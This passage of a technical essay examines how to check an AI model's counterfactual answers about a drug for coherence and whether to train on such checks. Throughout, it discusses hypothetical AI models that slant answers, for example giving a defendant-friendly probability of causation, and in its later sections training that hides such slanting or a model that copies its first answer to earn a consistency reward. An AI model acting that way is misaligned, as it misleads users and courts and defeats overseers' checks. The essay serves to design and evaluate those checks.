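| 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

θ can't be below 0.5, because half of all patients recover and they all have the gene. At exactly 0.5, everyone with the gene recovers, which leaves nothing for the pill to change.

These limits are sharp. For example, when θ is 0.6, a population can reach an influence of 0.2 if 40 per cent of patients lack the gene, 40 per cent have it and always recover, 10 per cent have it and recover only with the pill, and 10 per cent have it and recover only without the pill.

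The example is unusually favourable because the gene study fixes every number in its own model. In that model, five sixths of patients would recover with the gene but not without it (again with θ at 0.6), and the other sixth would never recover. Most studies leave a number in their own model undetermined, so the larger model may rule out only certain pairs of values.

In Gresele and colleagues' simulations, a second study shrank the set of possible models in some cases but hardly changed it in many others. A tester who adds one may therefore find that it changes nothing.

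The method assumes that no hidden factor affects both a cause and the outcome, which implies that the two causes are independent. A tester can check this independence with a sample that records both causes, even if it doesn't record recovery. Without the assumption of no hidden factors, each study leaves four free numbers instead of one. Adding a trial of that study's cause reduces the four to two. The larger model then has 64 unknown shares, which a linear program can still handle.

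Other evidence can serve as an anchor, such as the data on patients' characteristics that Xie and Li add to the program. The treatment must not be able to affect those characteristics, so age qualifies, but blood pressure measured a month into treatment doesn't.

### Why "it made no difference" is hard to refute

In every row of the table, the upper end of λ stays at 0.5, where the pill makes no difference to anyone. This is as Gresele and colleagues proved: without hidden common causes, a second study never rules out the least influential model. More precisely, if any larger model fits both studies, so does one in which each cause has the least influence its own study allows.

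The proof builds such a model. We label each cause so that, on average, it raises the recovery rate or leaves it unchanged. Gresele and colleagues show that we can then give the four combinations of causes recovery rates that fit both studies and never fall when a cause is added. We assign each patient a random number between 0 and 1, and the patient recovers if the number is below the rate for their combination. Anyone who recovers without the pill also recovers with it, because adding the pill never lowers the rate and the patient's number stays the same. The same is true of the gene, so neither cause ever harms anyone in this model, which is the one with the least influence.

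Therefore, no second study of this kind can rule out the answer "the pill made no difference". The drug in the main example does change the average, so its least possible influence is to help 20 per cent and harm nobody, which makes PN one third. In the version about a chemical and an illness, the lowest PN favours the defendant. Adding only studies of this kind makes the test lopsided, because a new gene study might expose an AI model that exaggerates the chemical's influence but could not expose one that gives the lowest PN to make claimants lose.

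Gresele and colleagues relate this to Karl Popper's view that a hypothesis gains support by surviving attempts to refute it. A model in which the pill has a strong influence gains some indirect support each time it fits a new study that might have excluded it. The model in which the pill has the least influence can't gain support this way, because no such study could have excluded it.

However, another kind of evidence can refute the least influential model that fitted the trial, in which the drug helps 20 per cent of patients and harms nobody. The proof doesn't apply when hidden factors affect both who takes the drug and who recovers. In the second invented survey, where patients chose for themselves, the drug must help at least 40 per cent of patients and harm at least 20 per cent, which rules that model out. A tester should look for both studies of other causes, which can lower the maximum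 influence, and surveys of people who chose their own treatment, which can raise the minimum.

### Evidence is different from another answer

The range of 0 to 0.5 for λ was sharp for the pill study alone. Adding the gene study leaves fewer compatible models, and the narrower range is sharp for the two studies together. This is consistent with the projection argument, which showed that coherence alone leaves every sharp range at its full width. Once both studies are in the program, further questions can't narrow the range for λ.

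The AI model's own statements about the gene can't replace the study. If it answered that 60 per cent of patients had the gene, its answer about the pill would have to stay within the limit of 0.2. But it could have answered 90 per cent, which would have raised the limit to 0.8.

Likewise, in the three-treatment example, the AI model can raise the limit on *z* by giving larger values for *x* and *y*, unless outside evidence fixes them. For a chronic condition, that evidence could come from a crossover trial, which gives each patient two treatments in turn. It would show directly how often the outcomes of A and B differ in the same patient, provided that the first treatment's effects wear off and the patient's condition doesn't otherwise change.

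### What assumptions can do

When no more evidence is available, a tester can narrow the range with an assumption. The best known is monotonicity, the assumption that the drug harms nobody. Combined with the trial and the first survey, it gives a PN of one third. The gene study led to the same figure using evidence rather than an assumption.

A different assumption gives a PN of 60 per cent. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) calls a model causally complete if it includes every cause of its variables, so that any remaining variation is pure chance. Suppose treatment is the only cause of recovery and the rest is chance. Knowing that a treated patient recovered then gives us no information about whether she would have recovered without the drug. Her chance of recovery without it would have been 40 per cent, the same as any untreated patient's, so PN is 60 per cent.

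Under the "more probable than not" standard, a claimant would lose with a PN of one third and win with a PN of 0.6, even though the data are identical and both sets of answers pass the joint test.

| Assumption | PN | Share helped | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.4 |
| The drug never lowers anyone's chance of recovery | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 |
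| The drug harms nobody | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| No other causes, only chance | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The last assumption is hard to believe for patients, because age, genes and disease stage affect recovery. Beckers accepts that a complete list of causes may be very hard to find in practice. He expects his approach to be most useful for systems people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes. If some causes are hidden, allowing for chance doesn't narrow the range by itself, as we saw earlier.

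The second row of the table is a compromise that Watson and Beckers call stochastic monotonicity. It allows luck and hidden causes, but in every hidden state the drug must leave the chance of recovery the same or raise it. This condition allows a PN twice as high as the assumption that the drug harms nobody would allow. Suppose 80 per cent of patients have an even chance of recovery whether or not they take the drug, while the other 20 per cent always recover with it and never without it. For every 100 treated patients, 60 recover, 40 of them by luck. Without the drug, half of those 40 would not have recovered, and neither would the 20 who always recover with it. PN is therefore 40 out of 60, or two thirds, even though the drug does not change most patients' chance of recovery.

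An assumption weaker than "the treatment harms nobody" can be enough to make a decision. Watson and Beckers consider a trial in which 49 per cent of patients recover with treatment and 21 per cent without it. A patient who gives harm three times the weight of benefit should accept the treatment if it harms fewer than 14 per cent of patients. The trial alone allows harm of up to 21 per cent, and hypothetical survey data lower that limit to 16 per cent, which is still too high to decide. Assuming stochastic monotonicity lowers it to 11.5 per cent, so the patient should accept the treatment.

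### How much an assumption can bend

A tester can ask how many exceptions to an assumption it would take to change the conclusion, rather than accepting or rejecting the assumption outright. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (Duarte, 2026) does this by setting a maximum share of the population for whom the assumption may fail, then recomputing the sharp bounds. The method also works for assumptions about hidden common causes and about which variables affect each other directly. Duarte defines the robustness value as the smallest maximum share at which the sign of an effect is no longer certain.

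In a court case, the relevant point is a PN of one half. Let *h* be the largest share of patients whom the drug might harm. Given the trial and the first survey, PN can then be anything from

1/3 to (0.1 + *h*)/0.3,

as long as *h* is no more than 0.2. The upper end reaches one half when *h* is 0.05 and 1 when *h* is 0.2. So if the drug harms just over one patient in twenty, and all of them are among those who took it, an AI model can coherently give a PN above one half. Monotonicity would have to be almost exactly true to rule that out.

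The data sometimes refute an assumption. Monotonicity and its stochastic version both require the survey's overall recovery rate to lie between the trial's two rates, which are 40 and 60 per cent. The first survey's rate of 50 per cent meets this requirement, but the second survey's rate of 80 per cent does not.

But passing shows only that some model fits both the data and the assumption. Watson and Beckers warn that the true model may still violate the assumption. In one experiment, they built a causal model from data on age, education and income, then hid age and tried to bound the probabilities of causation. They assumed that every probability in the model was at least a certain distance from 0 and 1. The true minimum distance was about 0.122, and assuming exactly that cut the width of the range for PN from 0.344 to 0.069. But the data were compatible with any assumed distance up to about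 0.159, so a tester who chose 0.15 would have seen no conflict, even though the resulting range might have excluded the right answer.

### Choose the model before the questions

Another way to limit steering is to have the AI model commit to certain numbers before the tester asks any questions. In the drug example, these could be the share of all patients who took the drug and recovered because of it, and the share who didn't take it but would have recovered because of it. With the trial and survey data, these two numbers determine all eight unknown shares. The tester can then calculate the answer to every question and compare it with the AI model's answer.

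This catches partial steering that the joint test would miss, such as the earlier shift of *z* from 0.4 to 0.6 when *x* and *y* are both 0.3.

But the causal model that the AI model commits to may itself be slanted. An AI model that knows the numbers are for a lawsuit can choose its two shares to suit that use. It has less opportunity to do so if it must choose a general rule before it learns which case the rule will apply to. One possible rule is to pick the causal model in which the treatment changes the fewest outcomes. A manufacturer would like this rule in court, where it gives a low probability that the product caused an illness, but less so in an advertisement, where it gives the lowest possible share of patients helped.

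The rule must select a whole causal model. "Give the lowest admissible answer to each question" fails because the answers may conflict, as the cautious adviser's did. The rule must also work for any possible data. No model fits the second survey if we assume that nobody is harmed, but "assume that as few as possible are harmed" selects one model, with 40 per cent helped and 20 per cent harmed.

Knowing exactly how a system works may not tell us which rule to use. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, discusses what a language model would have written if the prompt had been different. Suppose a model approves a loan application 60 per cent of the time with prompt A and 40 per cent with prompt B. It has just approved the application with prompt A. What is the chance it would have rejected the same application with prompt B?

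Beckers's basic rule is to run the language model again with the other prompt and ignore the first result, which gives an answer of 60 per cent. Other researchers use a method that keeps the counterfactual output close to the actual one. In this example, that means an application that fails with prompt A would also fail with prompt B, so all the approvals with B come from applications that would also have been approved with A. The answer is then 20 out of 60, or one third. Both figures match those for the drug, although here nobody disputes the approval rates.

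Beckers argues that the choice of rule depends partly on the purpose. Staying close to the actual output helps when comparing several language models efficiently, but it is a drawback when looking for an explanation, where the goal is to find a small change in the prompt that produces a very different output. A tester should therefore record the purpose along with the rule and check whether another reasonable rule would reverse the conclusion.

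### Whether the answers are about anything

If the choice of rule can move an answer from one third to 0.6, there may be no correct answer. The statistician Philip Dawid has argued since 2000 that many counterfactual claims are metaphysical, because no evidence could refute them, and that causal inference can do without them. Judea Pearl replies that these claims can have empirical content if someone might later observe the factors that are now hidden.

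The gene studies support Pearl's reply. If an AI model says the drug helps 60 per cent of patients and harms 40 per cent, its answer implies that no gene carried by 40 per cent of patients can prevent recovery both with and without the drug. Researchers could prove the answer wrong by finding such a gene. Gresele and colleagues conclude that data on new variables can refute a causal model that no amount of data on the old variables could.

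But their own theorem shows that studies of that kind can't refute the models with the least influence. And if recovery depends partly on pure chance, there may be no further variable to discover.

Beckers takes a position between Dawid and Pearl. He agrees with Dawid that the hidden variables that would fix every outcome in advance don't always correspond to anything real, but he thinks counterfactual probabilities are still meaningful when a model includes all the real causes. For the patients with an even chance of recovery with or without the drug, he would say that someone who recovered on it had a 50 per cent chance of recovering without it. That follows from how he defines a counterfactual in a world with chance. A rule that kept each patient's luck the same would give 100 per cent instead. No gene study could decide between the two answers, because the model is assumed to include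 every cause already.

An AI model's number can therefore depend on undiscovered facts, on a convention about chance, or on both. New evidence can correct the part that depends on facts, but for the convention, a tester can at most require the AI model to state it and apply it to every question.

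## Decide whether to train or select models on the check

So far, testers have used the check only to measure an AI model's answers. A developer could also use it to change them, by subtracting the incoherence distance from the reward during training or by releasing the version of a model with the smallest distance. Both methods are appealing for counterfactual questions because they don't require any known correct answers. But every coherent list of answers gets the same perfect score, whether or not it is accurate.

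### What the penalty rewards

The AI model in the earlier example reported that the drug helped 50 per cent of patients and harmed 10 per cent, when its best estimates were 30 and 10. Training could reduce its distance of 0.10 to zero by lowering the first answer to 30, which would remove the steering. It could also do so by raising the second answer to 30, which would hide the steering. Both changes reduce the penalty equally, so the rest of the training determines which one occurs. If users also rate the answers, and prefer to hear that the drug helps half of all patients, the second change keeps their ratings high.

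Selecting models on the check has the same weakness. Suppose the true shares are 30 and 10 per cent. One version of the model answers 30 and 11, which gives a distance of 0.005, and another answers 60 and 40, which gives a distance of zero. A developer who picks the version with the smaller distance releases the second, although its answers are much less accurate.

An incoherent list can be repaired in a way that never makes it less accurate overall. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues to show that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest point of a suitable convex set lowers their total squared error, whatever the truth turns out to be. ("Nearest" here means the smallest sum of squared changes, not the smallest maximum change.) The same geometry applies to the drug example, where the nearest coherent pair to 50 and 10 is 40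 and 20. This repair lowers the total squared error from 0.04 to 0.02 if Model B is true, and from 0.10 to 0.08 if Model A or Model C is true.

Training might not take this route, though. Answers of 50 and 30 also have a penalty of zero, but if Model B is true, they double the original error from 0.04 to 0.08. The guarantee also requires a convex joint set, so it can fail if the tester assumes independent hidden factors.

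A developer could limit the drift by fixing the target before training starts. According to *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026), directly rewarding self-consistency can lead a video model to predictions that agree with one another but are wrong, such as outlines of objects that contain nothing. The paper's method instead computes a consensus answer for each input in advance and rewards agreement with that answer. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains language models to make their explanations match their behaviour, mentions a similar option of using the initial model as the reference. For the drug, the fixed target would be 40 and 20. That would stop the answers drifting to 60 and 40, but the share helped would still be 10 points above the AI model's best estimate.

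### An early attempt to find truth through consistency

The hope that consistency could pick out the truth has already had one serious trial. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for it in language models' internal activations. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes/no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for each and removes the average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions. A probe, which is a small classifier, then turns the activations into probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that the two statements are true. Training the probe needs no correct answers. It minimises the average of

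[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. Answering 0.5 every time would satisfy it, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero.

The results looked promising. The probe's accuracy averaged 71.2 per cent over five models and ten datasets, while the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one label, averaged 67.2. A classifier trained on correct answers reached 83.7. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's stayed above 80.

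Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that the consistency condition is not specific to knowledge. Let *h* be any way of labelling the questions 0 or 1, for example by whether they contain the letter k. Set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term is (*h* − *h*)² = 0, and the second is zero because one of the two probabilities is zero, so any labelling achieves a perfect score. They also proved, for a symmetrical version of the formula, that swapping any probe's verdict on any set of questions leaves its score unchanged.

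These theorems show that such probes exist. As Farquhar and colleagues say, they don't show that training finds them or that a simple probe can express them. To address that gap, they ran experiments in which they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. In many runs the probe learned to separate the two words perfectly but did no better than chance at telling whether the review was positive. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice instead, the probe learned to predict what Alice thought. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the same problem, that even after the difference between "yes" and "no" is removed, the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

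Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated consistency methods to have similar trouble, because a language model can also represent what someone else believes. In the drug example, Model C could be the view of a pressure group, and its answers would be just as coherent as the language model's own best estimates.

### Adjusting forecasts until they agree

Paleka and colleagues worked with stated forecasts instead of activations. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, wraps around an existing forecaster and answers a question in three steps:

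1. Write one or more logically related questions, such as the question's negation.
2. Ask the original forecaster for a probability for each.
3. Find the consistent prices at which a trader would make the largest guaranteed profit against those forecasts, and return the price for the original question.

For the earlier forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, the system returns about 0.45 for the event. The new forecaster can still be inconsistent. Suppose the original forecaster gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6 and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. For the question, the system compares the first two forecasts and returns about 0.55. For the paraphrase, it compares the last two and returns about 0.65. Paleka and colleagues therefore also applied the system to its own output, up to four times. Each round doubles the number of forecasts needed for a check on two questions,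 so four rounds can take 16.

They tested it on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with three checks: negation, paraphrase, and the rule that links a forecast to its conditional forecasts. More rounds improved consistency on whichever check the system used, with the largest gain on negation and the smallest on the conditional rule. Adjusting for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But neither accuracy nor consistency on other checks reliably improved.

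The trader's profit is also a guaranteed improvement in the forecasts' total logarithmic score, but the system returns only one of those forecasts, which can explain the lack of any gain in accuracy. If the event happens, lowering its forecast from 0.5 to 0.45 makes that forecast worse. The improvement comes from the forecast for the negation, which falls from 0.6 to 0.55 and which the user never sees. The total gain is also small, about 0.01.

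Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could "Goodhart" the measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They suggest drawing a random sample of checks for each question, since passing many checks should be harder for a model that overfits one. They also suggest training against an adversary that writes checks it predicts the model will fail.

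### The case for training on coherence

Ordinary training scores one answer at a time, and some faults don't show up that way. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a language model that agrees with whatever the user believes. Each reply may look reasonable, and only a comparison between users reveals the problem. They propose to maximise

(score on individual answers) + *λ* × (consistency across related answers),

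where *λ* sets the weight on consistency. They keep the first term to prevent trivial solutions. Even so, they cite a 2026 experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models built for the purpose more sycophantic.

Dragonevskiy gives a mathematical reason why more ordinary training might not be enough. Suppose half of all documents on a subject assert a claim and half deny it. Of those that assert it, 70 per cent are in a formal style, compared with 30 per cent of those that deny it. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after a casual one. Both numbers correctly predict whether a document in that style asserts the claim. But a user's choice of style is no evidence about the claim, and someone who buys a bet on it at 0.3 and sells the same bet at 0.7 gains 0.4 whether the claim is true or not. Training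 on more documents of the same kind won't close this gap, because the model already predicts them perfectly.

Andrews argues for penalties that are zero exactly when some well-defined set of beliefs or preferences could explain the answers. The penalty for probabilities is the Dutch-book profit described earlier, and two others cover spending and investment choices. The proofs come from de Finetti's theorem and its counterparts in economics, and Andrews adds results on when the other two penalties are exact and how to compute them. He ran no training experiment, so there is no evidence on how the penalties affect accuracy. He says they are for measurement and regularisation, "not a standalone objective". He also suggests having a second model propose new problems based on earlier failures. Andrews and Sarkar propose their linear program as a training reward but don't test it either.

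There is some evidence that training for accuracy improves coherence. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a language model for accurate forecasts and found fewer conflicts on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, although they hadn't trained it for consistency. That doesn't show that training for coherence would improve accuracy.

### What happened when a penalty went into training

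Dragonevskiy did test the reverse. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and the control runs trained it only to answer factual questions correctly. Other runs added a penalty when the probabilities for a statement and its negation didn't add up to 1, or when the model assigned a statement different probabilities in Russian and English.

In the first experiment, the penalty made the answers far more consistent, but in two of the four runs the model stopped tracking the truth. It could satisfy the penalty by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

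A second experiment, with ten runs in each group, added another penalty, called an anchor, only for statements about the real world. The penalty was (*p* − *t*)², where *p* is the model's probability for a statement and *t* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Dragonevskiy also reduced the weight on consistency and kept the version from each run that did best on accuracy and consistency together on a separate set of questions. The table gives averages across runs.

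| | First control | Penalty alone | Second control | Penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence, statement and negation | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Incoherence, Russian and English | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 86.2% | 78.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 95.0% | 70.4% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

With the anchor, coherence improved and accuracy fell little or not at all. The 1.6-point rise in accuracy on new facts is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 3 points, so I wouldn't call it a gain. The anchor alone doesn't explain the improvement in coherence, because runs with the anchor but no consistency penalty were no more consistent between Russian and English than the control.

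Another experiment used a learned adversary, much as both Andrews and Paleka et al. had suggested. A small network chose among eight combinations of bets, without being told which four could never guarantee a profit. It learned to put 75 per cent of its stakes on the four that could. Training against it made the model about as coherent as before, but accuracy on chains of comparisons averaged only 73.5 per cent.

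Scaling up to a model of 7 billion parameters also caused trouble, with accuracy on facts falling to 51.3 per cent in one of four runs. Different settings avoided this, but each had only two runs. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Dragonevskiy kept the pre-registered criteria in the project's own files, not in a public registry.

As an alternative to training, Dragonevskiy adjusted the untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent on questions about statements and their negations but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent on pairs of equivalent questions. The drop is consistent with the guarantee about squared error because the adjustment minimised the largest change instead of the sum of squared changes, and accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 an answer is.

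The anchor is the hard part to copy for counterfactual answers, because nobody knows the true share of patients a drug helps. A developer could use simulated patients whose response types are all known. But if the simulated trial's results are consistent with any share from 20 to 60 per cent, the AI model would learn to answer with the average share across the simulations that fit those results. The developer's choice of simulations would then determine where in that range the answers fall, which is itself a form of steering unless the developer discloses the choice.

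### Rewarding answers that survive a round trip

*Better Think Thrice* reports accuracy gains from its check but does not prove that the check improves accuracy. In the check, a language model answers a question, changes it, then undoes the change, and passes if its last answer matches its first. The simpler way to use the check is to sample responses until one passes, which took about four attempts on average. The other is to reward the model for passing during training. This training uses the same batches of questions that later measure accuracy, but not their correct answers.

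On school mathematics problems with an added condition or irrelevant detail, both methods usually beat asking directly and giving worked examples, and training did slightly better than resampling. Qwen models were an exception on the problems with irrelevant detail, because the worked examples in the prompt made them worse. They improved when the prompt contained only instructions. On altered computer programs, Llama models gained accuracy but others lost it. On the original school problems, the methods did little or no better than worked examples alone.

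Matching can help when each question has one right answer and the model's mistakes vary. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time and otherwise gives one of four equally likely wrong answers. If two attempts are independent, they match 40 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of the matches are right. If the model always makes the same mistake, only 69 per cent of the matches are right. When the question is what share of patients a drug helps, we have no reason to expect the model's most frequent answer to be the true value.

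A model can also learn to earn the training reward by copying its first answer into its last, since the first answer is still in its context. *Better Think Thrice* recommends stopping training early, and found signs of copying in a small Llama model that trained for longer. Generating the three steps separately, and passing on only the previous answer each time, would keep the first answer out of the model's context when it gives the last, but would take more computation.

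### Flag errors, hold checks back or reward coherence

I would start by using the check only to flag errors in counterfactual answers that someone will rely on. When a list fails, the tester sends the conflicting answers to a person, along with the certificate that shows why they conflict. A failure is sound evidence of an error no matter how the developer trained the AI model. The evidence linking coherence to accuracy in forecasting comes from existing models, and the link may not hold for models trained to pass the check.

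Flagging becomes selection if the tester keeps asking until a list passes. An AI model that picked its answers at random would pass after an average of three attempts with three treatments, and 22 or 23 with four. The tester should therefore keep every failed list and report how many there were.

If a developer trains on coherence, some checks should stay out of training. The results for ArbitrageForecaster suggest that new examples of the same check aren't enough. A developer who trains on the shares helped and harmed could hold back all questions about three or more treatments, as well as some drugs and some wordings. If the distance falls on the training questions but not on the others, the AI model has learned only a few equations. Held-out checks lose their value when the developer uses them to choose between versions, so one set should remain unused until the end. Held-out checks also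 can't detect a slanted causal model if the AI model applies it to every question.

Rewarding a model for passing the check makes most sense for faults that vary with the user or the wording, because those faults create conflicts between sessions and questions with known answers can serve as an anchor. Dragonevskiy's results suggest that training can reduce such conflicts without much loss of accuracy, at least in small models. The drawback is greater for counterfactual answers, because the reward also trains the AI model to keep slanted answers consistent. Passing the check later is then weaker evidence that the answers came from one causal model.

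A developer who uses the reward anyway should record the AI model's answers before training and compare them with those afterwards. For example, the answers before training might be that the drug helps 50 per cent of patients and harms 10 per cent. If the figures afterwards are 40 and 20, training has made the smallest repair. If they are 60 and 40, the distance is also zero, but the reported share of patients harmed has quadrupled without any new evidence about the drug.
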